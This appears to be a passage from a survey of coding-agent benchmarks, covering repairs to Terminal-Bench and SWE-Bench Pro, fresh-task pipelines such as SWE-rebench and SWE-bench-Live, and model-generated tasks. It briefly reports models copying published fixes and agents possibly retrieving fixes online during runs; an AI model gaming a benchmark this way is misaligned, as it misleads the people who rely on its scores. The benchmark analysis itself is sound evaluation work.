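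Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores changed by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places on the leaderboard. The rank correlation between the versions was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 would mean an identical order.

A few tasks accounted for most of the change. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. One of these tasks requires a single file that works in two programming languages, and its pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after a change to the tests alone. Together, the five tasks raised the average score by about 3.4 points. Some repairs lowered pass rates. In a task on fixing a document's layout, a broken environment had left the verifier with nothing to compare against, so it accepted wrong answers. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3%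 to 36.7%.

The gains were uneven because 19 of the 28 revised tasks were hard. Fixing a hard task raises an agent's score only if the agent can solve the fixed version. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness gained over 7 points more than the general trend and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost ground.

Faulty time limits are harder to identify. Task writers had based the limits on their own use, and some were so tight that even the reference solution barely finished. The repair gave the reference solution at least 1.5 times the resources it needed. That makes a task feasible, but agents may take longer than the reference solution. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of all failed attempts still ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code.

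With up to 32 times the standard time limit, few attempts by the larger models timed out, but the repairs could still change how agents ranked. GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks on version 2.1 than on 2.0 and overtook GPT 5.4, whose total barely changed. A comparison of two agents can therefore depend on both the benchmark version and the time limit.

### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues went further with SWE-Bench Pro V2. They began with all 731 public tasks, discarded 89 and released the other 642. They repaired 391 of the released tasks, and the remaining 251 changed only through improvements to the shared grading software.

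Early rounds fixed container files and revised many instructions. Two audits then looked for remaining faults. In the first, an agent compared each task's instructions, tests and reference solution without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. In the second, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 each attempted every task in two harnesses, and a judge model decided whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had missed. This supports Nadgir and colleagues' argument about strong agents.

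Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 flagged tasks. They rejected many of the flags, most often claims that an instruction gave away the solution. Of the 200 tasks, 68 were edited, 43 stayed unchanged and 89 were removed from the benchmark. Tasks with weak tests made up the largest group removed, because the engineers did not write new tests.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, checked each edited instruction by writing a fix from the new text alone. The edit went into the benchmark only if that fix passed the hidden tests. This is a strong check that the instruction contains enough information, because the engineer could not unconsciously fill gaps from the reference solution. It cannot show that the tests would accept every other correct fix or reject a wrong one.

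Dan and colleagues say that they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%, counting a task as repaired if any of its own files changed, however small the effect. OpenAI's estimate is about half as high, but it covers only tasks with faults serious enough to make the grade unreliable. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task files that Dan and colleagues changed were for grading, often to run just the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Excluding these leaves 257 tasks, or 35%, close to the 34.1% that OpenAI's engineers found. The two groups may not have picked the same tasks, but the similar totals suggest that they broadly agree on how much of the benchmark had serious faults.

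On V2, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, failing four, and the weakest of the 11 systems, Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. Each task was solved by at least one system, so none is impossible. Overly strict hidden tests can no longer be lowering the best systems' scores by more than a fraction of a point. These scores are weaker evidence that the systems' solutions are correct, because weak tests and memorised fixes would also push scores towards 100%.

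The models, the tasks, the grading and the network rules all changed between the old version and the new one, so the rise from 80.3% to 99.4% should not be read as 19 points of progress. Two examples show how a repair can raise a score. The old verifier could not apply its hidden tests if an agent had edited a certain kind of test file, and for this reason alone it failed 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. In one task, the tests expected an application's name without its ".app" ending, but the instruction did not say so. No configuration had solved that task before the rule was added to the instruction, and all five systems in the comparison solved it afterward.

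Dan and colleagues also released a Hard split of 51 tasks to separate systems near the top. Scores on it range from 52.9% to 98.0%. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it across runs, and experts removed three of the 54 tasks that qualified.

Some failures are bad luck, so a set of tasks chosen because certain models failed them looks harder than it is and puts those models at a disadvantage. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini solved 30. If Gemini's failures were used to help choose the Hard tasks, part of that gap comes from the selection.

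The more serious problem is that 39 of the 51 instructions changed after the tasks were selected. Models had failed those tasks with the old instructions, but the published scores come from runs with the new ones. Some tasks may have qualified only because their instructions were incomplete, and may no longer be hard. A fairer split would use the final instructions throughout, with separate runs for selecting tasks and scoring systems. Ranking the top systems would still be difficult because each of the 51 tasks is worth two points, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the published split does not separate the top four.

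### Comparing scores across versions

The Terminal-Bench results suggest that a repair preserves the broad order of agents whose scores are far apart. It is less reliable when scores are close. When Aggarwal and Hu counted every solution that passed the loosened tests, 28 of the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified changed rank, some by 10 places. Many of those entries already had similar scores, so a few extra tasks were enough to reorder them.

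Replacing a benchmark can also change agents' scores and rankings. In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied published fixes, and replaced it with DeepSWE. As The Decoder reported, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, although neither agent had changed.

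Absolute scores on different versions of a benchmark aren't directly comparable. For Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the version 2.1 score as 1.04 times the version 2.0 score plus 2.1 points, so an agent that scored 60% on the old version would be expected to score about 64.5% on the new one. But Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the line, an error larger than many of the gains developers announce. Measuring a trend across a repair requires running at least some old systems on the new version.

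Version numbers at least show that such a run is necessary. Buchanan and colleagues want each release to include a digital fingerprint of every task's contents, so that even a small edit is visible. Scores published under one benchmark name have often covered different tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. The effect is probably small, since leaving out Epoch's 16 unreliable tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points. The harness needs a version number too. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was about 40% more accurate in one release of the Codex harness than in a later one.

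Maintainers also disagree about how to repair a task whose instruction doesn't match its tests. Dan and colleagues keep the tests and add the missing requirement to the instruction, because loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Buchanan and colleagues more often loosen the test, because spelling out what it checks gives the agent part of the solution. Both objections are sound. One of Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests, for example, accepts any absolute file path that contains the word "pylint", including wrong ones. Two teams repairing the same task can therefore leave it at different levels of difficulty. Terminal-Bench 2.0 already has two competing repairs. The Chinese company Z.ai released the first, which corrected 11 mismatched tasks by editing their instructions. Version 2.1 later repaired the same 11 tasks but adopted Z.ai's solution for only four.

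Changing only the tests makes it easier to measure progress over time, because anyone who has the old solutions can grade them again without rerunning the agents, as Aggarwal and Hu did. If the instruction or the time limit changes, the old solutions were written for a different task, so the old agents have to attempt the new one.

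## Collecting fresh tasks from software repositories

Repairing a task set takes expert time and leaves the answers public. But developers keep fixing bugs on GitHub, where SWE-bench got its tasks, so GitHub can also supply tasks newer than any given model. Two large pipelines collect them in the SWE-bench format. The cloud company Nebius runs SWE-rebench, and researchers at Microsoft run SWE-bench-Live. Both use language models for the installation work that people did for SWE-bench.

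### How SWE-rebench makes a task

For *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) started from about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues in more than 30,000 Python projects. They kept a pull request if developers had merged it, it changed both code and tests, it touched no more than 15 files, and its issue text was longer than ten characters. They also dropped pull requests linked to several issues, which avoids the fault in the task sympy-18199, where the tests covered three issues but the agent saw only one. About 153,400 pull requests remained, roughly a third of the original set.

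Each candidate task then needs a working environment. The pipeline groups tasks by project version, so tasks from versions 1.2.0 and 1.2.3 share one environment. An open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, selects the files likely to explain installation, such as the README, and uses them to write a recipe with a Python version, a list of packages, an install command and a test command. It writes up to three recipes per task. When a recipe fails, the model uses the error log to revise it. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the projects.

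Before settling on this method, Badertdinov and colleagues tried it on 18 SWE-bench tasks that people had already installed by hand. One installation recipe per task worked for 6 of the 18, three recipes for 8, and ten for 9. An agent that could run commands and react to the results succeeded on 8 in one attempt but used far more computing power. Some failures were unrelated to installation. The software that reads test results could not always parse output from projects with their own test systems, such as Django, so a pipeline can drop a project only because its tests print results in an unusual format.

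The third step runs the pull request's tests before and after the developers' fix, as in SWE-bench. At least one test must fail before the fix, and all must pass after it. The pipeline then records the exact version of each installed package, so that a later rebuild doesn't pick up newer ones. The pipeline produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, about 14% of the candidates.

In the last step, a model labels each task for the clarity of its issue, the quality of its tests and its difficulty, but no tasks are removed based on these labels. In one published example, from a small project called typedflow, the issue contains the complaint that "the new syntax doesn't work" and mentions the lifetime of cache tables, and the hidden test checks that one table's lifetime equals 1. The task stayed in the dataset even though the labelling model gave its issue text a 3, the worst grade on the scale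 that SWE-bench's human annotators used.

### The SWE-rebench leaderboard

Nebius tests models on a much smaller selection, which at publication had 294 tasks from 169 projects, all based on issues from 2025. Each task's fix could change at most three files and contain at most 500 words. The issue had to be in English and between 16 and 1,000 words long, no more than 50 tests could go from failing to passing, and the difficulty label had to be low or moderate. Nebius did not filter by the clarity or test-quality labels.

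One further rule does target overly strict tests. Badertdinov and colleagues excluded tasks whose tests, when run on the unfixed code, stop with an error about a missing import or attribute. A test typically produces this error when it calls a function that the agent was never told about, so the rule should catch a case like pylint-4551, whose tests import get_annotation. It also excludes some sound tasks, such as those in which the bug itself is an import error. It could miss a case like Django's edit_only, because an unknown parameter usually causes a different kind of error.

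Nebius runs every model itself, five times on each task, in one simple harness with the same prompt and a context limit of 128,000 tokens. The repeated runs matter because an agent's results can vary on the same task. According to SWE-rebench (2026), the leaderboard's own page, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34 of the 57 tasks for February 2026 in all five runs and 40 in at least one. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved more tasks at least once (42) but fewer in all five runs (24). The page reports the average pass rate, the share of tasks solved at least once in five tries (pass@5), and a standard error. The standard error reflects how much a model's score varies between runs on the same tasks, but it doesn't measure how the score would change with a different set of 57 tasks.

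Using a single harness makes models easier to compare, but most people don't use them that way. The leaderboard also lists a few commercial agents in their own harnesses for reference. Claude Code, with Opus 4.6 as its main model, scored 58.4% on the February tasks, while Opus 4.6 alone in Nebius's harness scored 65.3%. Nebius notes that commercial agents sometimes ask a question or wait for confirmation, and nobody answers in an automated run. This may explain part of the difference.

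The leaderboard marks a result as possibly contaminated if the chosen period includes any task created before the model's release. This is stricter than LiveCodeBench's rule, which uses the training cutoff, because a model's training data normally ends some time before its release. It also doesn't rely on developers reporting their cutoffs correctly. However, a new model usually comes out after the latest tasks were created, so it can't get an unmarked result until the next batch. For example, the version of GPT-5.4 dated 5 March 2026 joined the leaderboard that month with results on February's tasks.

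The mark covers only training, but an agent might also find the fix during a run. The agents' instructions allow them to install missing packages, which suggests that the containers have some network access, and a newer release of the project being repaired could contain the fix. Nebius switches off the built-in web search for Claude Code and Codex. Another agent, Junie, has no such switch, so Nebius checked by hand that its runs had not relied on web searches "beyond the task's original GitHub repository". That exception is hard to defend, since the developers merged the fix into that repository.

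### How SWE-bench-Live differs

Zhang and colleagues first selected projects by popularity. In April 2025, GitHub had 8,577 Python projects with more than 1,000 stars, the site's equivalent of a bookmark. They then required more than 200 issues and pull requests, more than 200 copies made by other users, and a codebase at least 60% Python, which left 3,316 projects. Of those, 2,609 had a valid open-source licence. The first SWE-rebench pipeline had no minimum number of stars, so it included projects like typedflow.

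The popularity filter makes it likely that the software matters to someone, but popular projects are also the most familiar to models. A bug filed last month in the plotting library Matplotlib is surrounded by mostly older code. Chen and colleagues' renaming experiment suggested that familiarity with a project raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by several points, and collecting new issues from famous projects does not remove that advantage.

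SWE-bench-Live builds its environments with an agent called RepoLaunch. The agent reads the files that explain how to build a project, chooses a base container with the right version of Python, then installs packages and runs tests. When something fails, it tries a different approach, and it may search the web for help. A second agent runs the test suite and reports any failures back to the first. Once the number of failures is tolerable, RepoLaunch saves the container. It builds a separate environment for each task's snapshot of the code, whereas SWE-rebench uses one environment for all tasks from the same version of a project.

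Old code often fails to install because it doesn't specify which versions of other packages it needs, so the installer picks the newest. Zhang and colleagues placed a filter between the installer and Python's package index so that the installer can choose only from versions that existed on the date of the code snapshot. SWE-rebench instead records package versions after the first successful installation. This keeps the environment stable from then on, but it can't help if today's packages have already made that installation impossible. The date filter should therefore make it possible to install some older code that the SWE-rebench method can't.

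Zhang and colleagues also ran the tests several times and kept only tasks that gave identical results each time. This removes many tasks with flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the code.

The 1,319 tasks in the first release come from 93 of the 2,609 eligible projects. About a third of the tasks (444) come from five projects: the package manager Conan, a checker for Amazon cloud templates, Matplotlib, the AI toolkit Haystack, and Pylint. The release covers many more projects than SWE-bench, which has 12, but Conan alone supplies a tenth of the tasks, so agents that do well on Conan have an advantage.

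### What gets through the filters

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the first Nebius pipeline and gives the clearest record of where tasks are lost. The new pipeline covers 20 programming languages, replaces the written recipes with an interactive setup agent, and ends with 32,079 tasks from 3,617 projects.

| Stage | Pull requests left | Kept at this stage |
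|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| Linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9% |
| Project has enough stars and closed issues | 583,809 | 72% |
| Installs, and a test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 | 7% |
| Judge models find the issue clear | 33,049 | 80% |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% |

About one pull request in 920 becomes a task. The requirement for a linked issue removes 91% of the pull requests that have tests. This excludes much of everyday programming, because developers often change code without anyone filing an issue first.

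The steepest drop comes at installation and testing. The setup agent made one attempt per project and succeeded on about 20% of them. Many of the others could be installed. In a trial on 103 tasks with known installation steps, the best configuration succeeded 27% of the time on one attempt and 63% of the time within ten. The pipeline makes only one attempt to limit cost, which favours projects that install easily. Typical causes of failure were missing system libraries, private package sources and the wrong version of a compiler or language. The pipeline also excludes software that needs several services running together, such as a website with a separate database, because each task has to fit in one container.

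If Nebius used a better setup model or allowed more attempts, projects that earlier releases had missed would enter the pool. The average difficulty, and with it agents' scores, could then change even if developers were filing the same kinds of issues as before.

Limiting the size of fixes also affects scores. In V2 the median fix changes three files and 34 lines, and one fix in ten changes nine files or more. The leaderboard's limit of three files would exclude a large share of such a pool. Zhang and colleagues found that on SWE-bench-Live, the OpenHands harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file. It solved fewer than 10% of tasks whose fix changed three or more files, and none whose fix changed seven or more. Models have improved greatly since 2025, but a pool limited to small fixes will still saturate sooner than one that includes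 large ones.

The before-and-after test run is the strongest check in all three pipelines because it shows that the tests distinguish the broken code from the developers' fix. It doesn't detect overly strict tests or incomplete issue descriptions, both of which OpenAI's reviewers found in SWE-bench Verified.

Running more tests catches more of the damage an agent does, but it also increases the chance that a flaky test will fail a correct solution. SWE-rebench originally ran only the tests in the files that the pull request had changed, so an agent could break something elsewhere without losing credit. V2 runs each project's full suite. SWE-bench-Live has a median of 1,865 pass-to-pass tests per task, against 51 in SWE-bench. Larger suites make the repeated runs more important, but three runs reliably catch only the tests that fail often. A test that fails one time in twenty will pass three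 times in a row about 86% of the time (0.95³).

### How good the automatic quality labels are

Nobody reads the tasks, so the quality labels are the main substitute for human review. Badertdinov and colleagues trained the labelling model on human annotations from SWE-bench Verified. On 413 held-out examples, they report accuracies of 79% for issue clarity, 67% for test correctness and 81% for complexity.

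Accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. The annotators rated 329 of the 413 issues as clear enough, so a program that called every issue clear would be right 79.7% of the time, slightly more often than the trained model. The table shows the same comparison for all three labels, along with how many of the rarer cases (unclear issues, faulty tests, and tasks that take more than an hour) the model found.

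| Label | Always guessing the commoner class | Trained model | Rarer class found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue clarity | 79.7% | 79% | 20% |
| Test correctness | 56.4% | 67% | 42% |
| Complexity | 75.8% | 81% | 71% |

The clarity label is nearly useless for filtering out unclear issues. It flagged about 17 of the 84 unclear issues, and more than half of the issues it flagged were actually clear. Training did not raise the labeling model's accuracy above its original 80%.

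The test label has some value. In the validation set, 44% of tasks had faulty tests. Removing every task the model flagged would have cut this to just over a third, but would also have discarded about 35 sound tasks. The complexity label is the best of the three and the only one the leaderboard uses. The leaderboard therefore controls the difficulty of its tasks reasonably well, but has no comparable control over whether they are fair. These figures all come from SWE-bench's 12 well-known projects, and the model may do worse on thousands of obscure ones.

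The team warns on its website, SWE-rebench, that some tasks may be unsolvable or poorly described, which could make success rates look lower. It accepts this risk because manual checking costs about $100 per task, whereas V2's model calls to set up all 21,692 projects cost about $1,900 in total, or six cents per finished task. Running the tests also took 26,400 hours of computing time.

V2 filters for clarity using three judge models, which read each issue along with the fix and the tests. The pipeline keeps a task only if all three rate the description adequate. In a test against the human annotations, a single judge with this prompt flagged only 10% of the underspecified issues, although 83% of its flags were correct. Three judges should catch more, and the filter removed 20% of the tasks.

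Many unclear issues probably still remain. The published accuracy figures imply that annotators rated about 38% of SWE-bench's issues as underspecified, counting the harshest of three ratings. If V2's raw tasks were underspecified at the same rate, and the judges removed only underspecified tasks, then 18 of the 80 tasks left from every 100, or 23%, would still be underspecified. The real share by this harsh standard is likely higher, because the judges surely removed some tasks that were fine.

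V2 also has more specific warnings, which a model assigns after reading the task. They cover tests that require names not given in the issue, links to outside pages that the agent may not be able to open, and tests that fail because of changes elsewhere in the project. Badertdinov and colleagues compared tasks with and without such warnings, matched for language and size of fix. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 22% of the tasks without warnings and 6% of those with them, and the other four models showed a similar pattern.

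The warnings clearly identify tasks that agents fail, but it is less certain that those tasks are unfair. An agent that fixes the reported bug but breaks another feature has made a real mistake, and Badertdinov and colleagues accept that the warning for such cases doesn't always indicate a defect in the task. Dropping every flagged task from a leaderboard would leave fewer unfair tasks, but it might also remove some where careful work makes a difference.

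### Training on the output of the test pipeline

Fresh tasks prevent a model from memorising their answers in training, but a developer can still train the model on thousands of older tasks from the same pipeline. These older tasks have the same format and kinds of tests, and often come from the same projects.

The pipelines exist partly to supply training tasks for coding agents. Developers now commonly train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward if the tests pass. This requires many automatically graded tasks, as does a refreshed benchmark. Badertdinov and colleagues presented the original 21,336 tasks both as training material and as a source for the leaderboard, and they designed V2 mainly for training. In *RepoLaunch* (2026), Li and colleagues likewise offer Microsoft's setup agent for building both test and training sets.

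Nebius says it uses a filtered version of SWE-rebench for its own reinforcement learning, and links to that version in the forum thread *How can I find all instance_ids that come with a Docker image?* Other groups had already trained open-source agents on its earlier collection, SWE-bench Extra.

Some of this is ordinary contamination. According to the SWE-rebench dataset page, the leaderboard uses a subset of the released tasks, so anyone who trains a model on the full dataset also trains it on the original test questions. The release-date mark covers that case, but it can't detect a model that was trained only on older tasks and is then tested on new ones.

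Such a model may learn that reproducing the error first usually helps, that hidden tests tend to resemble the existing ones, or how a particular project names its functions. With enough practice, it may also get better at guessing an unstated name that a strict test requires. Most of this knowledge and skill is useful to a working programmer too, so it would be wrong to discount the whole gain as if it came from leaked answers. But a higher score on fresh GitHub issues is hard to interpret, because it may reflect a general improvement in programming or one largely confined to small Python bug fixes with tests attached. Two models with the same general ability could also score differently because only one developer trained on this format.

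Nobody has measured this effect on the SWE-rebench leaderboard. Badertdinov and colleagues list the lack of a training experiment as a limitation of the V2 paper. To test for the effect directly, researchers could train two copies of one model for the same length of time, one on the pipeline's older tasks and the other on different coding work, then compare them on new tasks from the pipeline and on an unrelated benchmark. If the copy trained on the pipeline's tasks did better only on the pipeline's new tasks, its advantage would be due to practice with the format. Keeping some projects out of the training set would separate the effect of that practice from familiarity with particular codebases.

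V2 also adds more than 120,000 training tasks from pull requests that have no linked issue. A model writes each problem description from the pull request and the fix. A judge model checked 509 of these descriptions and found that 23% revealed implementation details that the reference description did not, and 2.4% gave away the solution outright. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore recommend these tasks only as a larger, less reliable resource for training.

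### How the two pools run in 2026

Nebius has changed the SWE-rebench leaderboard's rules as well as its tasks. With the February 2026 batch, it removed the worked example from the prompt and the limit of 80 steps per attempt. For some tasks, it also began telling agents the names and inputs of the functions that the tests call. This last change addresses the most common fault in strict tests, as Dan and colleagues did by adding missing requirements to SWE-Bench Pro's instructions. Each change can raise scores on its own, so differences between January and February scores may reflect these changes as well as the new tasks.

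Monthly batches were small, with 47 tasks for November 2025 and 57 for February 2026. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Nebius has since moved to larger, less frequent batches, beginning with 110 Python tasks for March, April and part of May, and plans to add other languages. Nebius also retires older models from the leaderboard as new ones arrive. This saves money, but it ends the reruns of older models that would show whether a new batch is harder than the last.

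In June 2026, Andriushchenko published 860 of the leaderboard's tasks, divided by month, as a package that anyone can run with an agent of their choice (*SWE-rebench leaderboard*, 2026). Many of these tasks date from 2025, so to test a recent model only on fresh tasks, users have to select the months after its release themselves. Results from a different harness are not comparable with Nebius's own.

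SWE-bench-Live has moved closer to a fixed benchmark. By June 2025 it had grown to 1,565 tasks from 164 projects, according to the project's website (SWE-bench-Live, 2025). That September, the team decided to add 50 checked tasks a month to its test set and freeze two smaller sets, lite and verified, which it uses for leaderboard comparisons. Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live* page gives fairness and the cost of testing as the reasons. Sets for several languages and for Windows followed in January and March 2026.

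Freezing makes results comparable again, but it brings back the contamination problem. The 300 tasks in the lite set, as first published, all come from issues created by March 2025. When the team added results for Claude 4.5 in December 2025, it warned that the model might have seen the answers, because the model's training data ran to July. The pool is still growing, but the frozen sets age in the same way as SWE-bench.

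Scoring is less centralised than at Nebius, since outside teams run their own agents and submit the results. Users have reported task drift, so Microsoft advises running the reference solution three times before a test and excluding any task it fails. Microsoft allows teams to report their pass rate over only the tasks that worked on their own machine at the time. This is fair, since a broken task shouldn't lower an agent's score. But if 10 tasks in a set of 300 have stopped working, an agent with 90 passes scores 31.0% instead of 30.0%, and another team may exclude a different 10. Comparing two submissions properly therefore requires the list of tasks counted in each score.

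## Using models to write new tasks

A language model can write tasks on demand, aim for a chosen difficulty and produce answers that nobody has published. A pipeline that collects GitHub issues is limited to problems that developers have already fixed, and those fixes are public.

Most systems of this kind run a loop. They start from a seed, which is an existing task or environment, and have a model propose a variant. They check that the variant has a solution, measure its difficulty, and keep or discard it. A kept variant can become the next seed. Checking is the hard part because an invented task comes with no merged fix to show that it can be solved, so the system also has to produce a solution and show that it is correct.

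### TRACE: repeating a recorded solution

Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks*, built a system called TRACE and applied it to GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer by browsing the web, reading files and running code. A proposer agent studies a question and suggests ways to make it harder. An executor agent tries some of these suggestions with real tools and records every action and result. It writes a new question only after this, using the last recorded result as the answer.

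In one GAIA question, an agent must find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. In the harder version, it must use the paper's data and some calculus to work out how many kilograms of fish fit into identical open-topped cylinders made from 5 square metres of metal, with at most 80 kg in each.

A validator agent repeats each recorded step and compares the result with the record, which catches invented search results and dead links. It also audits the reasoning and judges whether the answer is unique and the task is harder than before. Repeating the steps can't show that the question as worded leads to this answer and no other, so that check depends on the validator's judgement. The validator, proposer and executor are all the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B.

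Finally, another model, Qwen3-235B, attempts each task without seeing the recorded solution, and TRACE drops the tasks that Qwen3-235B reliably solves. This removed 42 tasks in each of two rounds. The paper gives conflicting totals, but its scores are consistent with final sets of 73 and 69 tasks, so the filter removed more than a third of the tasks that had passed the earlier checks.

This filter also raises the share of faulty tasks, because a solver fails a task with a wrong recorded answer just as it fails a hard one. If 10 of 115 tasks were faulty and the solver failed all 10, dropping 42 sound tasks would raise the faulty share from 9% to 14%. The true share is unknown because Guo and colleagues did not have people review all the tasks.

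GPT-5-Mini scored 45.5% on GAIA, 26.0% after one round of TRACE and 17.4% after two. The other three models' scores also fell. Guo and colleagues take the models' longer answers as a sign that the tasks are truly harder, but an agent may also spend longer on a question whose recorded answer is wrong. The new tasks were also worse at separating the models. The best and worst of the four were 20 points apart on GAIA but only 5.8 points, or four tasks, apart after two rounds.

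### BenchEvolver: changing the solution first

Programming tasks allow a stronger check, because a slow program can confirm the output of a fast one. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a system that uses this check on LiveCodeBench, where the best models now pass more than 90% of the problems. A model rewrites a task's reference solution to solve a harder problem, then writes a matching problem statement and tests.

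In one seed task, each person in a group has a number, and a program must find who has the largest number that nobody else has. It can do this by counting once how often each number appears. In the first variant, the program must answer the same question for up to 500,000 different stretches of the list, and in the next, for paths through a tree. Counting from scratch each time would take too long, so the program needs a different algorithm.

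To check a new task, BenchEvolver compares three sets of example outputs. One comes from the new reference solution, one from a brute-force program that a model writes from the statement alone, and one from a model that reads the statement and works out the outputs itself. If any outputs disagree, the system tries to repair the task, and drops it if they still disagree after three repairs. The brute-force program also runs on the hidden tests, but it is too slow for the largest ones, so those have no independent check.

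A slow, correct program is usually much easier to write than a fast one, so the generator doesn't have to be stronger than the models under test. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 96.5% of a set of hard seed problems but only 56.8% of the variants it wrote from them.

BenchEvolver measures difficulty by giving each of two models four attempts. It accepts a variant only if the models' combined pass rate puts it at least one difficulty level above its seed. With GPT-5.4-mini as the generator, 45 of 65 seeds produced at least one accepted task, and Claude Opus 4.7 later judged 97.7% of the accepted tasks valid. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the problem before the solution, only 29 seeds produced a task and 79.3% of the tasks were valid, which supports writing the solution first.

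Six expert competitive programmers also reviewed 207 variants mixed in with their seeds, without knowing which was which. They rated the variants harder, with a median estimate of 2100 on the contest site Codeforces's scale, against 1125 for the seeds, and slightly clearer (4.83 out of 5, against 4.45). But the validity percentages come from Claude, not these experts.

People did check correctness for the published benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus. Of 90 variants, 64 passed human review and a difficulty filter. Adding 27 hard original problems brought the total to 91. Eight models scored between 27.5% and 62.6% on it.

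### TASTE: starting from a sequence of tools

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks for τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. Another model plays the customer. The agent uses tools to look up and change records, and it passes if the database ends in the correct state.

Benchmark authors usually invent a customer's request and then work out which tools it requires. TASTE chooses the sequence of tools first and has a model invent a customer who would need it. It builds each sequence one tool at a time, and a judge model labels the result plausible or implausible. These labels then change the odds for later sequences. The chance of choosing tool t after the two previous tools c is proportional to

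[ S⁺(t | c) / S⁻(t | c) ]^T

Here S⁺ is how often t has followed c in plausible sequences, and S⁻ is how often it has done so in the parts of sequences that the judge found faulty. The exponent T starts at 3 and falls towards 1, which makes the choices more varied over time. Steps such as changing a reservation just after cancelling it quickly become unlikely. On the airline tasks, the judge accepted 6.7% of sequences made from random tools and 86.7% of those generated after 3,000 rounds of this training.

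TASTE then draws 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones and takes a typical sequence from each group. This gives 50 airline tasks and 114 each for the shop and the phone company. A model writes the customer's instructions and the database records, and an automatic check confirms that the correct tool calls run. Next, a verifier agent has to complete the task with the correct calls as hints. These may be out of order, and about 30% of their details are blanked out.

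Keren and colleagues tested this verifier on 136 older tasks whose faults were known from a later correction of the benchmark. It accepted 75% of the valid airline tasks and 83% of the valid shop tasks. All the airline tasks it accepted were valid, as were 97% of the shop tasks it accepted, and the researchers conclude that a task that passes is "almost certainly valid". But only 17 of the 136 tasks were faulty, and the percentages imply that the verifier accepted two of them. If half of a generator's drafts were faulty, the same error rates would leave about 13% of the accepted tasks faulty, unless other checks caught them.

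Once a task passes the verifier, Gemini 3 Pro makes it harder without changing the correct tool calls. In the original version of one airline task, the customer gives his reservation numbers and pays with the card on file. In the harder version, he withholds the numbers, insists on paying with a MasterCard that isn't in his profile and claims a membership level he doesn't have. He also has a second, similar booking that the agent could change by mistake. Each harder version must pass the verifier too. If it keeps failing, TASTE tries a milder version and, if necessary, uses the original.

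The table shows pass rates on the corrected τ²-Bench and on the new tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer.

| Agent | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |

Keren and colleagues read by hand the 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and found all of them valid. This is good evidence that few of the 278 tasks, if any, are impossible. But the new tasks measure something different from the old ones. The average airline task now needs 11.4 tool calls instead of 2.8, so the scores reflect longer jobs as well as more difficult customers. Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. With GPT-5.2 in that role, Gemini 3 Flash solved 56% of the new airline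 tasks, up from 34%.

### Changing environments, feedback and verifiers

In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) change the environment around the tasks. Their system, ProEvolve, represents an online shop's data and tools as a graph. One programmed step adds a capability such as payment by instalments, the next adds shortcuts between existing data, and the last removes tools. A model writes the code for each version, and the system generates tasks to fit that version. This produced 200 versions of the shop and 3,000 tasks. Tests found no tool bugs in 96% of the versions, and ProEvolve filters out the rest before the next step. A model rather than people scored the quality of a sample of 200 tasks.

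Scores can rise as well as fall under this method. GPT-5 completed an average of 56% of the steps in each task in the original shop, 77% after the shortcuts and 45% after the removals. Li and colleagues attribute these differences to the changed environment, but each version also has its own tasks, which may account for part of each difference.

EvoProbe (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses models to write hacking puzzles, and uses agents' earlier failures to design the next ones. In the first round, for example, an agent failed to notice that a service had reused a secret random number when signing messages. A puzzle in the second round then required agents to exploit a known difference between two such numbers. Human reviewers made the final decision on every task and kept 66 of 169 candidates, one per puzzle category for each generating model in each round.

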